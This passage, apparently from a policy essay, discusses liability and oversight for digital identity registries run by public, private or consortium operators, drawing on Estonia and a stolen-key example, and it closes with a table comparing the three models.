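The objection to mixed models is therefore right about Estonia, but the law could remove much of the problem by making one organisation responsible to victims and leaving it to recover the money from whoever caused the fault. In the stolen-key example, a public registry would pay the sellers $4 million and then claim it from the contractor that had stored the key badly. The sellers would not have to find out whether the registry or the contractor was to blame. The contract would also need a deadline for passing on warnings from outside researchers, which would have prevented much of the argument over who knew what in 2017.

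This arrangement requires the state to waive its immunity for such claims and to hire contractors that can afford to pay. Contractors do not always share the state's immunity. In the lawsuit over the US personnel office, a federal appeals court denied it to a contractor accused of neglecting its own security duties.

The table compares the three models under ordinary law, without these additional safeguards.

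| | Public provision | Private provision | Consortium provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | Parliament, auditors and courts can demand information, but the operator may use the system for surveillance | Regulators see what the law or a contract entitles them to see | Members can inspect a shared system, while users and governments may have no seat |
| **Security** | One national registry is an attractive target, but the state can order a mass repair | The operator can act within hours, but may save money on protection that mainly benefits others | Members can pool warnings and expertise, but may disagree about urgent action |
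| **Accountability** | Voters and parliament can remove those in charge, and people can challenge exclusion, but immunity limits compensation | Customers can sue or leave, subject to liability caps and the cost of switching | Members can replace the operator, but victims may find little money and no one else to sue |
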